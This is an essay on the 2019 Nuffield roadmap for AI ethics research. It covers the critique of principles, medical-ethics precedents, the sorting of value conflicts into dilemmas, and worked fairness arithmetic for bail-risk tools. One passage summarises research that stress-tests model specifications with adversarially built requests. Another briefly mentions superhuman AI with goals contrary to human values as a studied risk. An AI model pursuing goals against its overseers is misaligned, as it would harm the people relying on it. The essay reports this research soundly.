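# The 2019 Nuffield roadmap for AI ethics research and its critique of principles

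## Why the report was written and what it recommends

In February 2019 the Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust that funds research on education, welfare and justice, published a plan for research on the ethics of artificial intelligence. Five researchers at the University of Cambridge wrote it. *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) reviewed what academics, governments and companies had written on the subject. By then at least ten organisations had issued "principles" for AI, which are short, general statements of a value or aim, such as fairness or privacy, that the use of AI should respect. The researchers thought these lists were a useful beginning but too general to guide decisions in particular cases, and they set out the research they thought should come next.

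### A commission for a new institute

The commission for the report grew out of a larger project, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body for research and public discussion on how data and AI affect people. In March 2018 the Nuffield Foundation announced that it would spend £5 million over five years to set up the institute, with partners including the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and the technology industry's association, techUK. At the time, the public was arguing about the alleged use of Facebook data by Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, and a self-driving car had just killed a pedestrian for the first time. In 1991 the foundation had set up the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which examines ethical questions in biology and medicine before regulators have to face them. The foundation's chief executive, Tim Gardam (2019), named the council as one model for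 the new institute in *Data science and the case for ethical responsibility*.

In the new Ada Lovelace Institute's 2018 prospectus, *Ensuring data and AI work for people and society*, its founders left open whether norms and principles can supply the rules or whether people are "forced into thinking through trade-offs". The 2019 Cambridge roadmap firmly supported the second view.

According to *Overview of the major ethical issues arising from data, algorithms and AI*, the Nuffield Foundation's page describing the grant, the team was to give a first systematic overview of the main ethical issues and identify a framework of under-explored ones. The team did survey the issues, but it came to doubt that any single framework could capture the whole field, and most of what it delivered is a set of questions for other people to research. Gardam writes in the foreword that these questions were to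 inform the institute's work programme and prompt proposals for the foundation's own research funding.

Jess Whittlestone, Rune Nyrup, Anna Alexandrova, Kanta Dihal and Stephen Cave wrote the report. Alexandrova had written a book on the philosophy of the science of well-being, and Cave and Dihal had published on the history of ideas about intelligent machines. All five worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where Cave was executive director. The centre began with a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. According to the University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence*, the founders wanted computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists to study the short-term and long-term consequences of AI.

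### The principles of 2017 and 2018

The Nuffield roadmap assessed lists of principles that were barely two years old. In January 2017, attendees of a conference at Asilomar in California drew up 23 principles on the conduct of research, ethics, and longer-term issues such as the limits of future AI. Several thousand researchers and others signed them. In November, the Université de Montréal published a draft declaration that referred to the well-being of all sentient creatures. A month later the IEEE, a professional association of engineers that also sets technical standards, issued general principles on human rights, well-being, accountability, transparency and the misuse of technology.

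More sets of principles followed in 2018. The Partnership on AI, whose members include many of the largest technology companies, published "tenets" that its members promise to uphold. In April, a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, proposed five principles for an AI code across all sectors. The fifth was that AI should never have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. Google published its own principles in June. Nearly every group wanted AI to serve the common good, harm no one, and respect fairness, privacy and autonomy.

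Cowls and Floridi, in *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework*, tried to boil the lists down. They took the Asilomar, Montréal, IEEE and House of Lords documents, added a statement by a European Commission advisory group on ethics, and counted 44 principles in all. Four principles that doctors and medical ethicists had used for decades covered most of this ground. Cowls and Floridi thought the fit unsurprising, because medical ethics also has to deal with new kinds of agents and patients. They found one thing missing and added a fifth principle for it:

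- **Beneficence:** AI should do good, by promoting the well-being of people and of the planet.
- **Non-maleficence:** AI should do no harm, whether through accident or misuse. Loss of privacy is a harm that all five documents address.
- **Autonomy:** people should keep the power to decide, including the power to decide which choices they hand to machines.
- **Justice:** the benefits of AI should reach people fairly, and its use should not add to discrimination.
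- **Explicability:** people should be able to understand how a system works and to hold someone accountable for it.

Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) published the synthesis that November in a journal article, *AI4People*, together with recommendations. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) warned that the number of proposed principles "threatens to overwhelm and confuse". The Cambridge authors, who were looking at the same documents, complained that five principles can conflict just as 44 can, though they did not object to consolidating the principles.

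They also wondered how meaningful the agreement was. Four of the five, all but Dihal, had written a conference paper called *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) alongside the report. In it, they distinguished a deep consensus, which many groups reach independently, from a shallow one, which arises because the groups have read similar papers and built on one another's work. They left open which had occurred.

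According to the report's footnotes, some of its authors had attended the Asilomar conference and helped to develop its principles, some had given evidence to the House of Lords committee, and some had taken part in the IEEE's initiative. Their centre also belonged to the Partnership on AI. They were therefore linked to four of the six initiatives described above. They deserve credit for disclosing this, and they knew from the inside how such lists are made, but they were not outside judges. Because members of one research centre were involved in so many of the initiatives, the shallow reading is somewhat more likely.

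### How the authors surveyed the field

The review covered more than 100 academic papers from computer science, philosophy, law and other disciplines, along with 20 policy documents, more than 25 popular books and news or media articles, and several reports on public engagement. The appendix says the policy documents include at least one from each of the seven continents, which would include Antarctica. The authors also held three workshops, each with at least twenty experts, and a series of smaller discussions with five to ten people.

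Whittlestone and colleagues reviewed papers published in 2017 by the main conferences and journals in AI, machine learning and data mining. In most of these venues, fewer than 1% of the papers dealt directly with the ethical or social impact of the technology. The review connects this with a "culture of disengagement" among engineers, who tend not to regard such questions as their job. The figure is rough, because the appendix gives no counts for individual venues and no rule for what counted as dealing "directly" with ethics. Researchers who cared about fairness or transparency also had specialist meetings to go to, and Whittlestone and colleagues note that interest had grown over the previous two or three years. The figure is fair evidence only that the subject was marginal in the mainstream of the field in 2017.

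Other disciplines had different gaps. Most philosophy papers labelled as AI ethics were about machines that did not yet exist, asking for instance whether an intelligent machine could have moral status. Work on existing systems took place in the less prominent field of information and computer ethics. Legal scholars did the most to distinguish the meanings of words such as "privacy". Policy reports from richer countries focused on risk and safe deployment, while those from developing countries focused on building skills and research. Public knowledge was also limited, and only 9% of respondents in a survey for the Royal Society had heard of machine learning.

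All of this comes from literature in English, which limits a report that asks researchers to take account of other cultures. The authors acknowledge that Western countries and Western intellectual traditions dominate the debate, and they recommend translating policy documents and research in both directions. They also chose news articles informally, taking pieces that academics often cited or recent ones from prominent outlets.

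### Three gaps and three tasks

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's project page calls the existing efforts praiseworthy but "unsystematic and often vague". The report breaks this criticism down into three gaps and recommends a task to address each.

| Gap in existing work | Task for research | One of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Central terms such as fairness and transparency have no clear, shared meaning | Concept building: separate the meanings, and build agreement where possible | How do disciplines, sectors and cultures differ in their use of a term? |
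| Discussions pay too little attention to conflicts between values | Resolving tensions: find out which conflicts practical solutions can remove, and find legitimate ways to settle the rest | Which ways of settling a conflict are most likely to win broad acceptance? |
| Evidence is lacking on what the technology can do, how it affects people and what different groups think of it | Developing an evidence base: study capabilities, uses and public views | How much could machine learning improve different public services? |

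The tasks depend on one another. People have to specify which kind of fairness they mean before they can tell whether an accurate algorithm conflicts with it, and whether the conflict is avoidable depends partly on what engineers can build. The report centres on the second task, under which it examines four tensions, including the one between accurate prediction and fair treatment.

The Nuffield roadmap defines "values" as commitments that are "deeply held and reasonably widely shared", meaning goals and ideals that people endorse after thought, defend to each other and use to organise their common life. This excludes mere desires and pleasures, as well as revealed preferences, the economist's term for what people's choices show that they want. The definition affects how the research should be done. If a company observes that customers hand over their data for a discount, it has learned something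 about their behaviour but, on this definition, not yet how much they value privacy. To learn that, somebody has to ask them and give them the chance to think about it.

The second term is "publics". The report uses the plural because scientists, officials, activists and other groups each have their own perspective, and because talk of "the public" tends to favour the dominant view over those from the margins. It also avoids setting a "lay public" against "experts", on the grounds that many kinds of people have relevant expertise. For example, a patient knows things about a hospital's use of data that the hospital's software supplier does not.

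### What the report leaves to others

The report uses the label "ADA-based technologies" for anything that rests on algorithms, data or AI, because the three overlap too much to treat separately. It refers to "implications", where others write of "risks", so as to include the benefits. It covers only issues that had emerged or were emerging in 2019, and leaves aside solutions that would need radical political or technological change, though it later welcomes studies of what these technologies could look like if nobody developed them mainly for profit or geopolitical advantage. It also concentrates on priorities for research and gives less attention to regulation. That focus is slightly at odds with the Nuffield Foundation's press release for the report, *AI ethics must move beyond lists of ‘principles’*, in which Cave warned that principles could distract from "measures with real bite, like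 regulation".

The first footnote leaves the longer-term challenges of advanced AI to other groups, "most notably" the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied the prospect of machines more intelligent than humans. The footnote refers to the institute's research agenda, Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), which concentrates on extreme risks: lasting totalitarian rule, war between great powers, superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values, and competition so fierce that everyone gives up what they care about to keep pace. The agenda divides the research into the technical landscape, the politics of AI, and the institutions that would ideally govern it.

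The Cambridge authors thought it worth studying how short- and longer-term priorities relate, and "how the two might better learn from one another". They took the idea no further, although the two groups were close. The Future of Humanity Institute was a partner in the Leverhulme Centre from the start, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015). Their subjects also overlap, since Dafoe asks about inequality, surveillance and the loss of jobs too. The risk of ruinous competition is a conflict between things people value, which is the kind of problem the Cambridge authors wanted to study in hospitals and courts. It was also not certain that the longer term was far off. Dafoe cites a survey in which the typical AI expert saw about a 10% chance that machines would outdo humans at every task within a decade.

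The six-page conference paper makes the philosophical argument. It compares AI ethics with medical ethics, sets out the weaknesses of general principles and explains why a focus on tensions would help. The report runs to nearly sixty pages and is mostly about what to do next. It includes the survey of the literature, a longer treatment of the four tensions and the full list of research questions. It covers the limits of principles in little more than a page, with a footnote referring the reader to the paper for the full case.

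## Why principles are not enough to guide decisions

In the conference paper, Whittlestone and colleagues at Cambridge credit principles with several uses. A short list condenses complicated questions into a few ideas that people from different fields can understand and commit to. It can give the values it names more weight when an institution makes a decision, and legislators and standards bodies can build on it. The public can also use it to see what companies and researchers have promised.

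Their complaint is that a list can do all of this and still leave a hospital manager or an engineer with no idea what to do. The argument has three steps:

1. To be useful in practice, principles have to be action-guiding, which means specific enough to help someone choose between competing demands in a concrete case.
2. The current lists are not action-guiding. Their principles are too general, they conflict once somebody applies them, and different groups understand the same words differently.
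3. Agreement on principles is therefore only a starting point, and the field should turn to the conflicts.

### Testing the argument on its own examples

Almost every list of AI principles includes a promise that AI will serve "the benefit of humanity" or the social good. Whittlestone and colleagues think people agree on such phrases "exactly because they carry with them few if any real commitments". A government that wants to automate its welfare system and a campaigner who wants to stop it can both appeal to the benefit of humanity. Whittlestone and colleagues contrast these phrases with the pledges some companies and researchers had made not to develop technology for autonomous weapons. Such a pledge names something the signatories will not build, so outsiders can hold them to it. But it matters only to one sector, and many people in the field reject it.

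The comparison suggests that principles lose support as they become more specific. If so, the broad agreement on the lists of 2017 and 2018 was weaker evidence of progress than it looked. One exception is the rule that doctors need a patient's informed consent, which is specific and has very wide support, but medicine took decades and several scandals to reach that agreement.

To show how principles can conflict, Whittlestone and colleagues cite the House of Lords committee on AI, which wrote that nobody should deploy a system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless the system can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. They contrast this with medical algorithms that are more accurate than doctors but that nobody can fully explain. A hospital that follows the rule cannot use such a tool, even if it would save lives.

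This rule is clear enough to guide the hospital, but it settles the choice between explanation and benefit in advance, without mentioning that there is a choice. The researchers admit that the severity of the conflict depends on what counts as "full and satisfactory". They suggest that a tool may sometimes be so beneficial and reliable that all its users agree to do without a full explanation. That condition is hard to meet. The study they cite on the accuracy of such algorithms was about forecasts for patients with disorders of consciousness, many of whom cannot consent, so somebody else has to weigh accuracy against explanation for them.

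The third problem is that the words in the principles can be interpreted in different ways. In the Nuffield report, Whittlestone and colleagues use a healthcare algorithm to show that "fair" has several meanings. Egalitarians want outcomes to be as equal as possible, utilitarians want the greatest total benefit, and others want the best result for whichever group does worst. Suppose a hospital can buy one of three tools, each of which would serve two equally large groups of patients. The invented scores below show the benefit to each group out of 100.

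| Tool | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Who would choose it as fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 | 70 | Egalitarians, because there is no gap |
| B | 85 | 75 | 80 | Those who put the worst-off group first, because its score is 75 rather than 70 |
| C | 98 | 70 | 84 | Utilitarians, because the total is highest |

These people could all sign a statement that the hospital's tool must be fair and then order different tools. Strict equality oddly favours A, even though both groups would be better off with B. Another view is that people should bear the results of their free choices but not of bad luck. Nobody can apply that view to the table without first deciding whether, say, smoking is a free choice. The answer also depends on how the hospital draws the groups, because a tool that treats men and women equally may still favour the young over the old. Similarly, an algorithm often cannot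 satisfy several plausible statistical measures of fairness at once.

The term "bias" also causes confusion because professions use it differently. A statistician calls a sample biased if it misrepresents the population, for example by including too many young men. In law and social psychology, bias usually means prejudice against a group. A dataset can therefore be unbiased in the statistician's sense and still reflect considerable prejudice. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* (Nyrup, 2021), by one of the roadmap's co-authors, cites an algorithm that used the cost of patients' past care to measure how much care they needed. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because the health system was already spending less on them, a problem that perfectly accurate spending records would not have prevented.

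Better definitions would clear up much of the confusion about bias, but they would not settle what is fair. When a libertarian prefers a definition based on free choice and a social democrat prefers one based on who gets what, they disagree about what justice requires. Whittlestone and colleagues conclude that such disputes often need a political solution, such as an institution whose decisions both sides accept as legitimate even when they dislike the result. Analysing the terms still helps distinguish these disputes from misunderstandings.

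### The older dispute in medical ethics

Much of this argument comes from a dispute in medical ethics that was almost thirty years old by 2019. The four principles that Cowls and Floridi applied to AI come from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress first published in 1979. *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics* (Annoni, 2026) reports that the word "principlism" began as a criticism of their approach. K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert coined it in 1990 for the practice of using principles in place of both moral theory and particular moral rules.

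Clouser and Gert pointed out that a principle such as John Stuart Mill's principle of utility sums up a whole theory, which people can consult when in doubt. Beauchamp and Childress instead based their four principles on what they found useful in several rival theories. Their critics thought this left the principles as little more than chapter headings, which "provide a guide only when no guide is needed". The principle of justice, for instance, names a topic without settling what is just. Whittlestone and colleagues make the same complaint about AI principles, and agree with Clouser and Gert that general principles tend to hide moral disagreements that people should discuss openly.

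The roadmap did not adopt Gert's remedy, which was to start from a systematic account of the morality that everyone shares, with rules such as "do not kill" and a procedure for hard cases. As Annoni explains it, people first describe the case in terms that anyone could understand, then ask whether they would want everybody to know that acting in this way is allowed in such cases. The action is justified if everyone would, and controversial if only some would. For the unexplained diagnostic tool, the verdict would probably be "controversial", which would leave the hospital no closer to a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* warns more generally that relying on grand theory in practical ethics would probably increase disagreement.

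Other critics wanted to start from cases. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived casuistry, a method that compares a new case with "paradigm" cases in which right and wrong are clear. One paradigm is the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Toulmin had worked with a national commission on research ethics and noticed that its members could often agree about cases, such as research on prisoners, even though they would never have agreed on their deeper reasons. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy went further, arguing that a feature that makes one action wrong may make another right, so a lie could sometimes be positively good. If so, general principles are unreliable even as a list of considerations.

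The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy convincingly answers the more radical versions. No two cases are exactly alike, so anyone who compares them needs to know which similarities matter, and principles provide that knowledge. Jonsen accepted this, while Toulmin held that principles are only reminders of what people have already decided. Dancy's view also offers little justification for a judgment beyond the claim that a perceptive person would see the case this way.

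Beauchamp and Childress never thought their four principles were enough. In their view, each principle is binding unless a weightier one overrides it in a given case, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Bioethics*, they set no fixed order of priority. To reach a decision, people must also specify and balance the principles. Specification means making a general principle precise enough for a particular kind of case. For example, "respect privacy" might become "do not give a software supplier patients' names unless it needs them for their treatment". Balancing means weighing the principles that still conflict.

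Beauchamp and Childress could therefore accept nearly all of the 2019 argument. It shows that an unspecified list of principles cannot guide decisions, but not that principles can never do so. Whittlestone and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and their favourite example of something that does guide action, the weapons pledge, is itself a principle. How far specification can go remains in dispute.

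### How far specification can go

Gert and his colleagues doubted that specifying principles could go very far. Annoni reports two of their objections. The first is that if every institution decides for itself what "respect for autonomy" means, the principle will mean different things in different places, and nobody can know in advance what it requires. The second is that there is no impartial test of a good specification, so two people can follow the method properly and reach opposite conclusions. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, adds that agreement on a general principle does not carry over to the rules that people derive from it. Even if a thousand people sign a statement that "AI should be fair", whoever writes a particular rule about fairness has to justify it separately.

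Some ethicists accept that there are limits to turning principles into specific rules. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006) favours weighing values over producing a large set of specified rules, and *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (2024) argues that no code can capture ethics completely.

AI companies have since tried specification on a large scale by training language models on "model specifications", long documents that combine general principles with detailed rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts in these documents. They do not cite the 2019 paper, but their results bear directly on its claim that principles conflict in practice.

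The researchers started from 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph assuring a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and a language model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests.

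Models from different companies may diverge simply because their makers want different things, so a test of five OpenAI models, all trained to follow the company's published specification, is more informative. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each answer complied. They found that all five answers failed to comply in 9.7% of the scenarios where the five models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least.

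Zhang and colleagues then read examples and found all three of the weaknesses that the 2019 paper had described:

- **Conflict:** OpenAI's specification told models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid causing harm. When a user asked for risky information that had legitimate research uses, a model that helped broke one rule and a model that refused broke the other.
- **Generality:** All five models refused to explain how to build a gun from household items for self-defence. Some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, while others offered nothing. The judges passed all the answers, because the specification did not distinguish the better from the worse.
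- **Interpretation:** A parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge approved the curriculum because it contained nothing false, and another rejected it because leaving out established science was not factual. Pairs of judges agreed only about 70% of the time.

This is good evidence that conflicts and gaps survive in a long and careful document, but poor evidence of how common they are, because the researchers designed the requests to cause trouble. Even so, the judges passed all five OpenAI models on 76% of a random sample of these requests. Some of the shared failures may also come from a flaw the models have in common, even where the specification is clear. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that where the specification is unclear, the choice between principles is left to the people who rate answers and to the training algorithm. Clouser and Gert had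 said much the same about "justice", which they argued leaves each person to decide what is just.

An institution can still decide who will settle the conflicts that a document cannot, and how. Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, propose a method for armed forces and other institutions whose mistakes are especially dangerous. They cite the 2019 paper for the point that principles do not include the correct way to balance them against each other. They recommend an independent ethics board that includes technical and legal experts and representatives of the institution, its suppliers and the people the system may affect.

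The board first divides the life of an AI system into stages, from procurement to retirement, and identifies the risks and the responsible people at each stage. It then asks what each principle is meant to protect, much as a judge interprets a constitution, and turns the answer into requirements. For example, before the British Ministry of Defence buys a system, the principle of "human-centricity" might require an analysis of the ethical risks and evidence that the supplier shares information when asked. Finally, the board decides when one principle takes priority over another. It might tolerate some secrecy from the supplier of a logistics system but almost none from the supplier of a system that selects targets.

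The last step improves on a bare list of principles because it produces rules of the form "in these conditions, this principle comes first". But the examples are hypothetical, and no such board had produced them. The method also only partly answers Gert's objection, since two well-run boards could still set different priorities. Taddeo and colleagues rely on the board's independence and broad membership to make the outcome fair, and they acknowledge that the method will achieve little unless the institution trains its staff and enforces the rules.

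### What principles need around them

Later in 2019, Mittelstadt cited the Nuffield report and focused on enforcement, arguing that principles work in medicine because the profession supports and enforces them. Doctors share the aim of improving patients' health and have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. They have a long professional history, from the Hippocratic oath to the Nuremberg Code, which followed the Nazis' experiments on prisoners. Ethics committees and professional boards have experience of turning principles into rules, and a negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise. AI developers had none of this to a comparable degree. They came from many professions, most worked for companies with duties to shareholders, and they needed no licence.

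This diagnosis differs from the one in the conference paper. If Mittelstadt is right, even a perfectly specified list would change little, because nothing would happen to a company that ignored it. The evidence partly supports this. One experiment tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body. Software engineers and students who had seen the code made much the same decisions as those who had not. Showing people a code once is a weak test of what years of professional training might do. However, Mittelstadt also cites a review of many studies, which found that having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour by itself. Codes had an effect when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

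That finding also helps the defenders of principles, who object to the first step of the argument. They say a principle can be useful without guiding any particular decision, because it shapes what members of a profession notice and what they would be ashamed to do. "Do no harm" does not tell a doctor whether to assist a suicide, yet medical schools have good reason to repeat it. Respect for patients' autonomy helped replace the older attitude that the doctor knows best, and a doctor who believes in it will take more trouble over consent than the form requires. Engineers who keep hearing about fairness may ask questions that engineers who think only about efficiency would not. This is plausible, and Whittlestone and colleagues partly concede it when they credit principles with making values more prominent in institutions. But a culture takes a long time to form, and a company can display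 its principles without changing anything else. Defenders of this view therefore want regulation as well.

Nyrup returned to the problem in 2021 with a proposal about procedure, using contact-tracing apps during the Covid-19 pandemic as the example. Some governments wanted to collect the data centrally so that researchers could learn from it, but experts in law and security feared for people's privacy. Everyone agreed that the apps should do good, but this did not resolve the dispute. Individual consent could not resolve it either, because such an app works only if enough people use it. When many people share their data, algorithms can also often infer private facts about those who refused.

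Nyrup borrows a solution from public health, where officials must ration treatment among people who disagree about what is fair. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the physician James Sabin proposed that such decisions are legitimate if the decision-makers publish their reasons, fair-minded people would accept those reasons as relevant, anyone can challenge the decision with new evidence or arguments, and some form of regulation ensures that these three conditions are met. A decision can be legitimate without being right, just as people can accept an acquittal after a fair trial while believing that the defendant was guilty. Under these conditions, a hospital could adopt the unexplained diagnostic tool if it published its reasons, answered objections and reconsidered when the evidence changed.

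In 2019 Nyrup and the other Cambridge researchers called for political processes that people could accept despite their disagreements, and these conditions describe such a process. Nyrup presents them as a complement to principles, partly because somebody still has to work out which reasons are relevant. Nyrup considers the existing lists of principles a useful starting point, but thinks they lean towards the values of liberal political philosophy and rarely mention others, such as solidarity, harmony or freedom from domination.

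## What a tension is and how it can be resolved

When a hospital or a court tries to follow several principles at once, the principles may conflict. In the conference paper, Whittlestone and colleagues call this a tension, which they define as a conflict between important values or goals in which "it appears necessary to give up one in order to realise the other". The word "appears" is needed because they also count conflicts that turn out to be illusory. In the Nuffield report, they add that the conflict is between pursuing two values in a particular use of technology, not between the values in the abstract. For example, a clinic may give up some privacy if it shortens its queues by analysing patients' records, but not if it does so by opening earlier.

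The roadmap examines four tensions, two of them about society, and illustrates each with an invented case. The first societal tension is between accuracy and fairness. A court uses an algorithm to estimate which defendants will reoffend if granted bail or parole. The algorithm is highly accurate on average, but among people who do not reoffend, it labels black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Defendants can hardly challenge it because its workings are a trade secret. The second is between personalisation and solidarity. An insurer forecasts each customer's medical, educational and care needs and tailors its cover to them. People pool their risks partly because nobody knows who will fall ill or lose a job. Once the forecasts remove that uncertainty, the fortunate see less reason to support public services for everyone else.

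The other two concern individual lives. In one, a hospital short of money gives a company its patients' scans and histories in return for an algorithm that greatly improves diagnosis. Better services then conflict with informational autonomy, a person's control over information about themselves, because nobody can predict how the company will use the data later. In the other, an automated assistant translates, answers scientific questions and produces art on request. This is convenient, but its users stop practising these skills, and culture narrows to a list of options ranked by popularity. This threatens self-actualisation, people's ability to carry out their own plans for life thoughtfully.

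To find more tensions, Whittlestone and colleagues suggest looking for three patterns:

- Some groups win and others lose, as when a medical algorithm improves results overall but worsens them for a minority with little data.
- A short-term gain has a long-term cost, as when faster innovation helps people alive today but leaves less time to make advanced systems safe.
- A local benefit causes a global problem, as when an algorithm advises individuals against vaccination and disease spreads.

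According to the roadmap, no known earlier work on AI ethics had explored in detail why focusing on tensions would help. That may be true of the lists of principles, but computer scientists had been proving theorems about conflicts between fairness measures since 2016, and the roadmap cites this work. Its more original contribution is to sort conflicts by what could resolve them.

### Three kinds of dilemma

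A true dilemma is a conflict between the values themselves, so no practical solution removes it. The roadmap's example is Antigone, the heroine of a Greek tragedy, who has a duty to bury her brother and a duty to obey the king who has forbidden it. In such cases, someone has to make a trade-off that people can accept as legitimate.

A dilemma in practice arises from limits on current technology, time or resources. For example, the most accurate algorithms tend to be complex and therefore hard to explain, but researchers have begun to make models more transparent without losing accuracy. An institution can deploy the technology now and accept a trade-off, or wait and invest in research. While it waits, people go without the technology's benefits. Whittlestone and colleagues suggest doing some of both.

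In a false dilemma, a further option already exists and the task is to find it.

The boundaries between true dilemmas, dilemmas in practice and false dilemmas are less clear than the names suggest. Whittlestone and colleagues treat delay as one of the further options that can make a dilemma false, but it is also one of the two responses to a dilemma in practice. Whether a hospital faces a false dilemma or a dilemma in practice may therefore depend on whether it really has to act now. Even Antigone's duties conflict only because Creon forbade her brother's burial. A more useful test is whether the decision-makers could change anything that would remove the conflict.

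Describing a choice as a trade-off also carries a risk, because it implies that something has to be sacrificed, and the party that says so may be the one that gains. Whittlestone and colleagues themselves warn that a company may claim privacy has to be given up without having properly studied other ways to reach its goal.

One of their own examples shows how easily this happens. They write that DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, faced a conflict between patients' privacy and the early diagnosis of acute kidney injury when it worked with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust. Their September 2015 agreement covered about 1.6 million partial records, with identifiable information on people treated in the previous five years, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*. HSF Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply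 with data protection law* (2017) explains that the records were used to test the clinical safety of Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury.

In July 2017 the British data regulator ruled that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act (Information Commissioner's Office, *Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust*, 2017). The trust had not adequately told patients about the tests. It had also assessed the privacy implications only after sending the data (news report, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *UK*).

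Neither failure was necessary for better diagnosis, so this part of the conflict was a false dilemma. Telling patients and doing the assessment first would have taken some time and perhaps meant losing the records of those who objected. The amount of data is a harder question, but at most it posed a dilemma in practice. A smaller or artificial set of records might or might not have been enough to test the app, and a privacy assessment done beforehand could have examined this. IBTimes UK's *Did Google and NHS break UK privacy law?* reproduces a statement in which the commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, said that innovation did not have to come at the expense of people's privacy.

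The conference paper's source for the case is Powles and Hodson's *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (2017), which criticises a lack of clarity and openness and raises the issue of power as well as privacy. Framing the case as a choice between privacy and diagnosis leaves out who gains from holding a population's medical records. The roadmap's hospital illustration also stipulates that the algorithm needs plentiful, transferable data, so it doesn't address whether that is true.

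Sometimes the further option is already in use. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. One called the trade-off between privacy and usefulness "the real challenge that we are always dealing with". Another described genetic research in which institutions collaborate without handing over their data, because each machine analyses only part of it. The researchers split up the work anyway because it is faster.

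### The bail case in numbers

Suppose a court uses a tool on two groups of 1,000 defendants each. Half of the first group and a fifth of the second would reoffend. All the figures are invented.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Non-reoffenders the tool flags | 75 of 500 (15%) | 30 of 800 (3.75%) |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 300 of 375 (80%) | 120 of 150 (80%) |

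The tool's maker can rightly call it fair because it flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and the people it flags are equally likely to reoffend in either group. But a defendant in the first group who would not have reoffended can also rightly object that the tool was four times as likely to flag them as someone in the second group who would not have reoffended.

The gap follows from arithmetic, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) gives the formula. If p is the reoffending rate, v the share of flagged people who reoffend and c the share of reoffenders caught, then

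share of non-reoffenders flagged = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

For the first group this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.6, or 15%. For the second it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.6, or 3.75%. If v and c are the same for both groups but p differs, the results must differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or catches nobody.

The court can equalize the two groups' false positive rates only by creating another disparity. It could lower the first group's rate to 3.75% and keep the chance that a flagged person reoffends at 80% in both groups, but the tool would then catch only 15% of the first group's reoffenders. Or it could let the second group's rate rise to 15% and still catch 60% of reoffenders in both groups, but flagged people would then have an 80% chance of reoffending in the first group and a 50% chance in the second.

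Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a flag. They considered three conditions:

1. A score means the same in each group: of the people who score 30%, about 30% reoffend.
2. People who do not reoffend have the same average score in each group.
3. People who do reoffend have the same average score in each group.

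All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at equal rates. They can hold approximately only if the data come close to one of these cases. The result applies to human judges as much as to algorithms. It also explains a public argument over COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts. Critics showed that COMPAS violated the second and third conditions, while defenders showed that it met the first. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

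This is a true dilemma, and Whittlestone and colleagues recognise that some definitions of fairness conflict fundamentally. But their bail illustration, which involves this kind of gap in false alarms, presents the conflict as one between fairness and accuracy. The conflict is between kinds of fairness, and better prediction would help. If 95% of flagged people reoffended instead of 80%, and the tool still caught 60% of reoffenders, it would wrongly flag 3.2% of the first group's non-reoffenders and 0.8% of the second's. The ratio between the groups would stay the same, but far fewer people would be wrongly flagged.

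*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a lower rate of false alarms does not always leave anyone better off. If police brought another 500 harmless people from the first group to court and the tool flagged none of them, the rate would fall from 15% to 7.5%, but the same 75 people would still be wrongly flagged. In addition, "reoffending" in such data usually means a new arrest, so if the police arrest one group more readily, some of the difference in p comes from policing.

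### How far accuracy and fairness conflict

Separately, a court can lose a lot of accuracy by adjusting its tool to satisfy a chosen measure of fairness. In the invented case, the first way of closing the gap would raise the number of mistakes in the first group from 275 to about 444, nearly all of them missed reoffenders.

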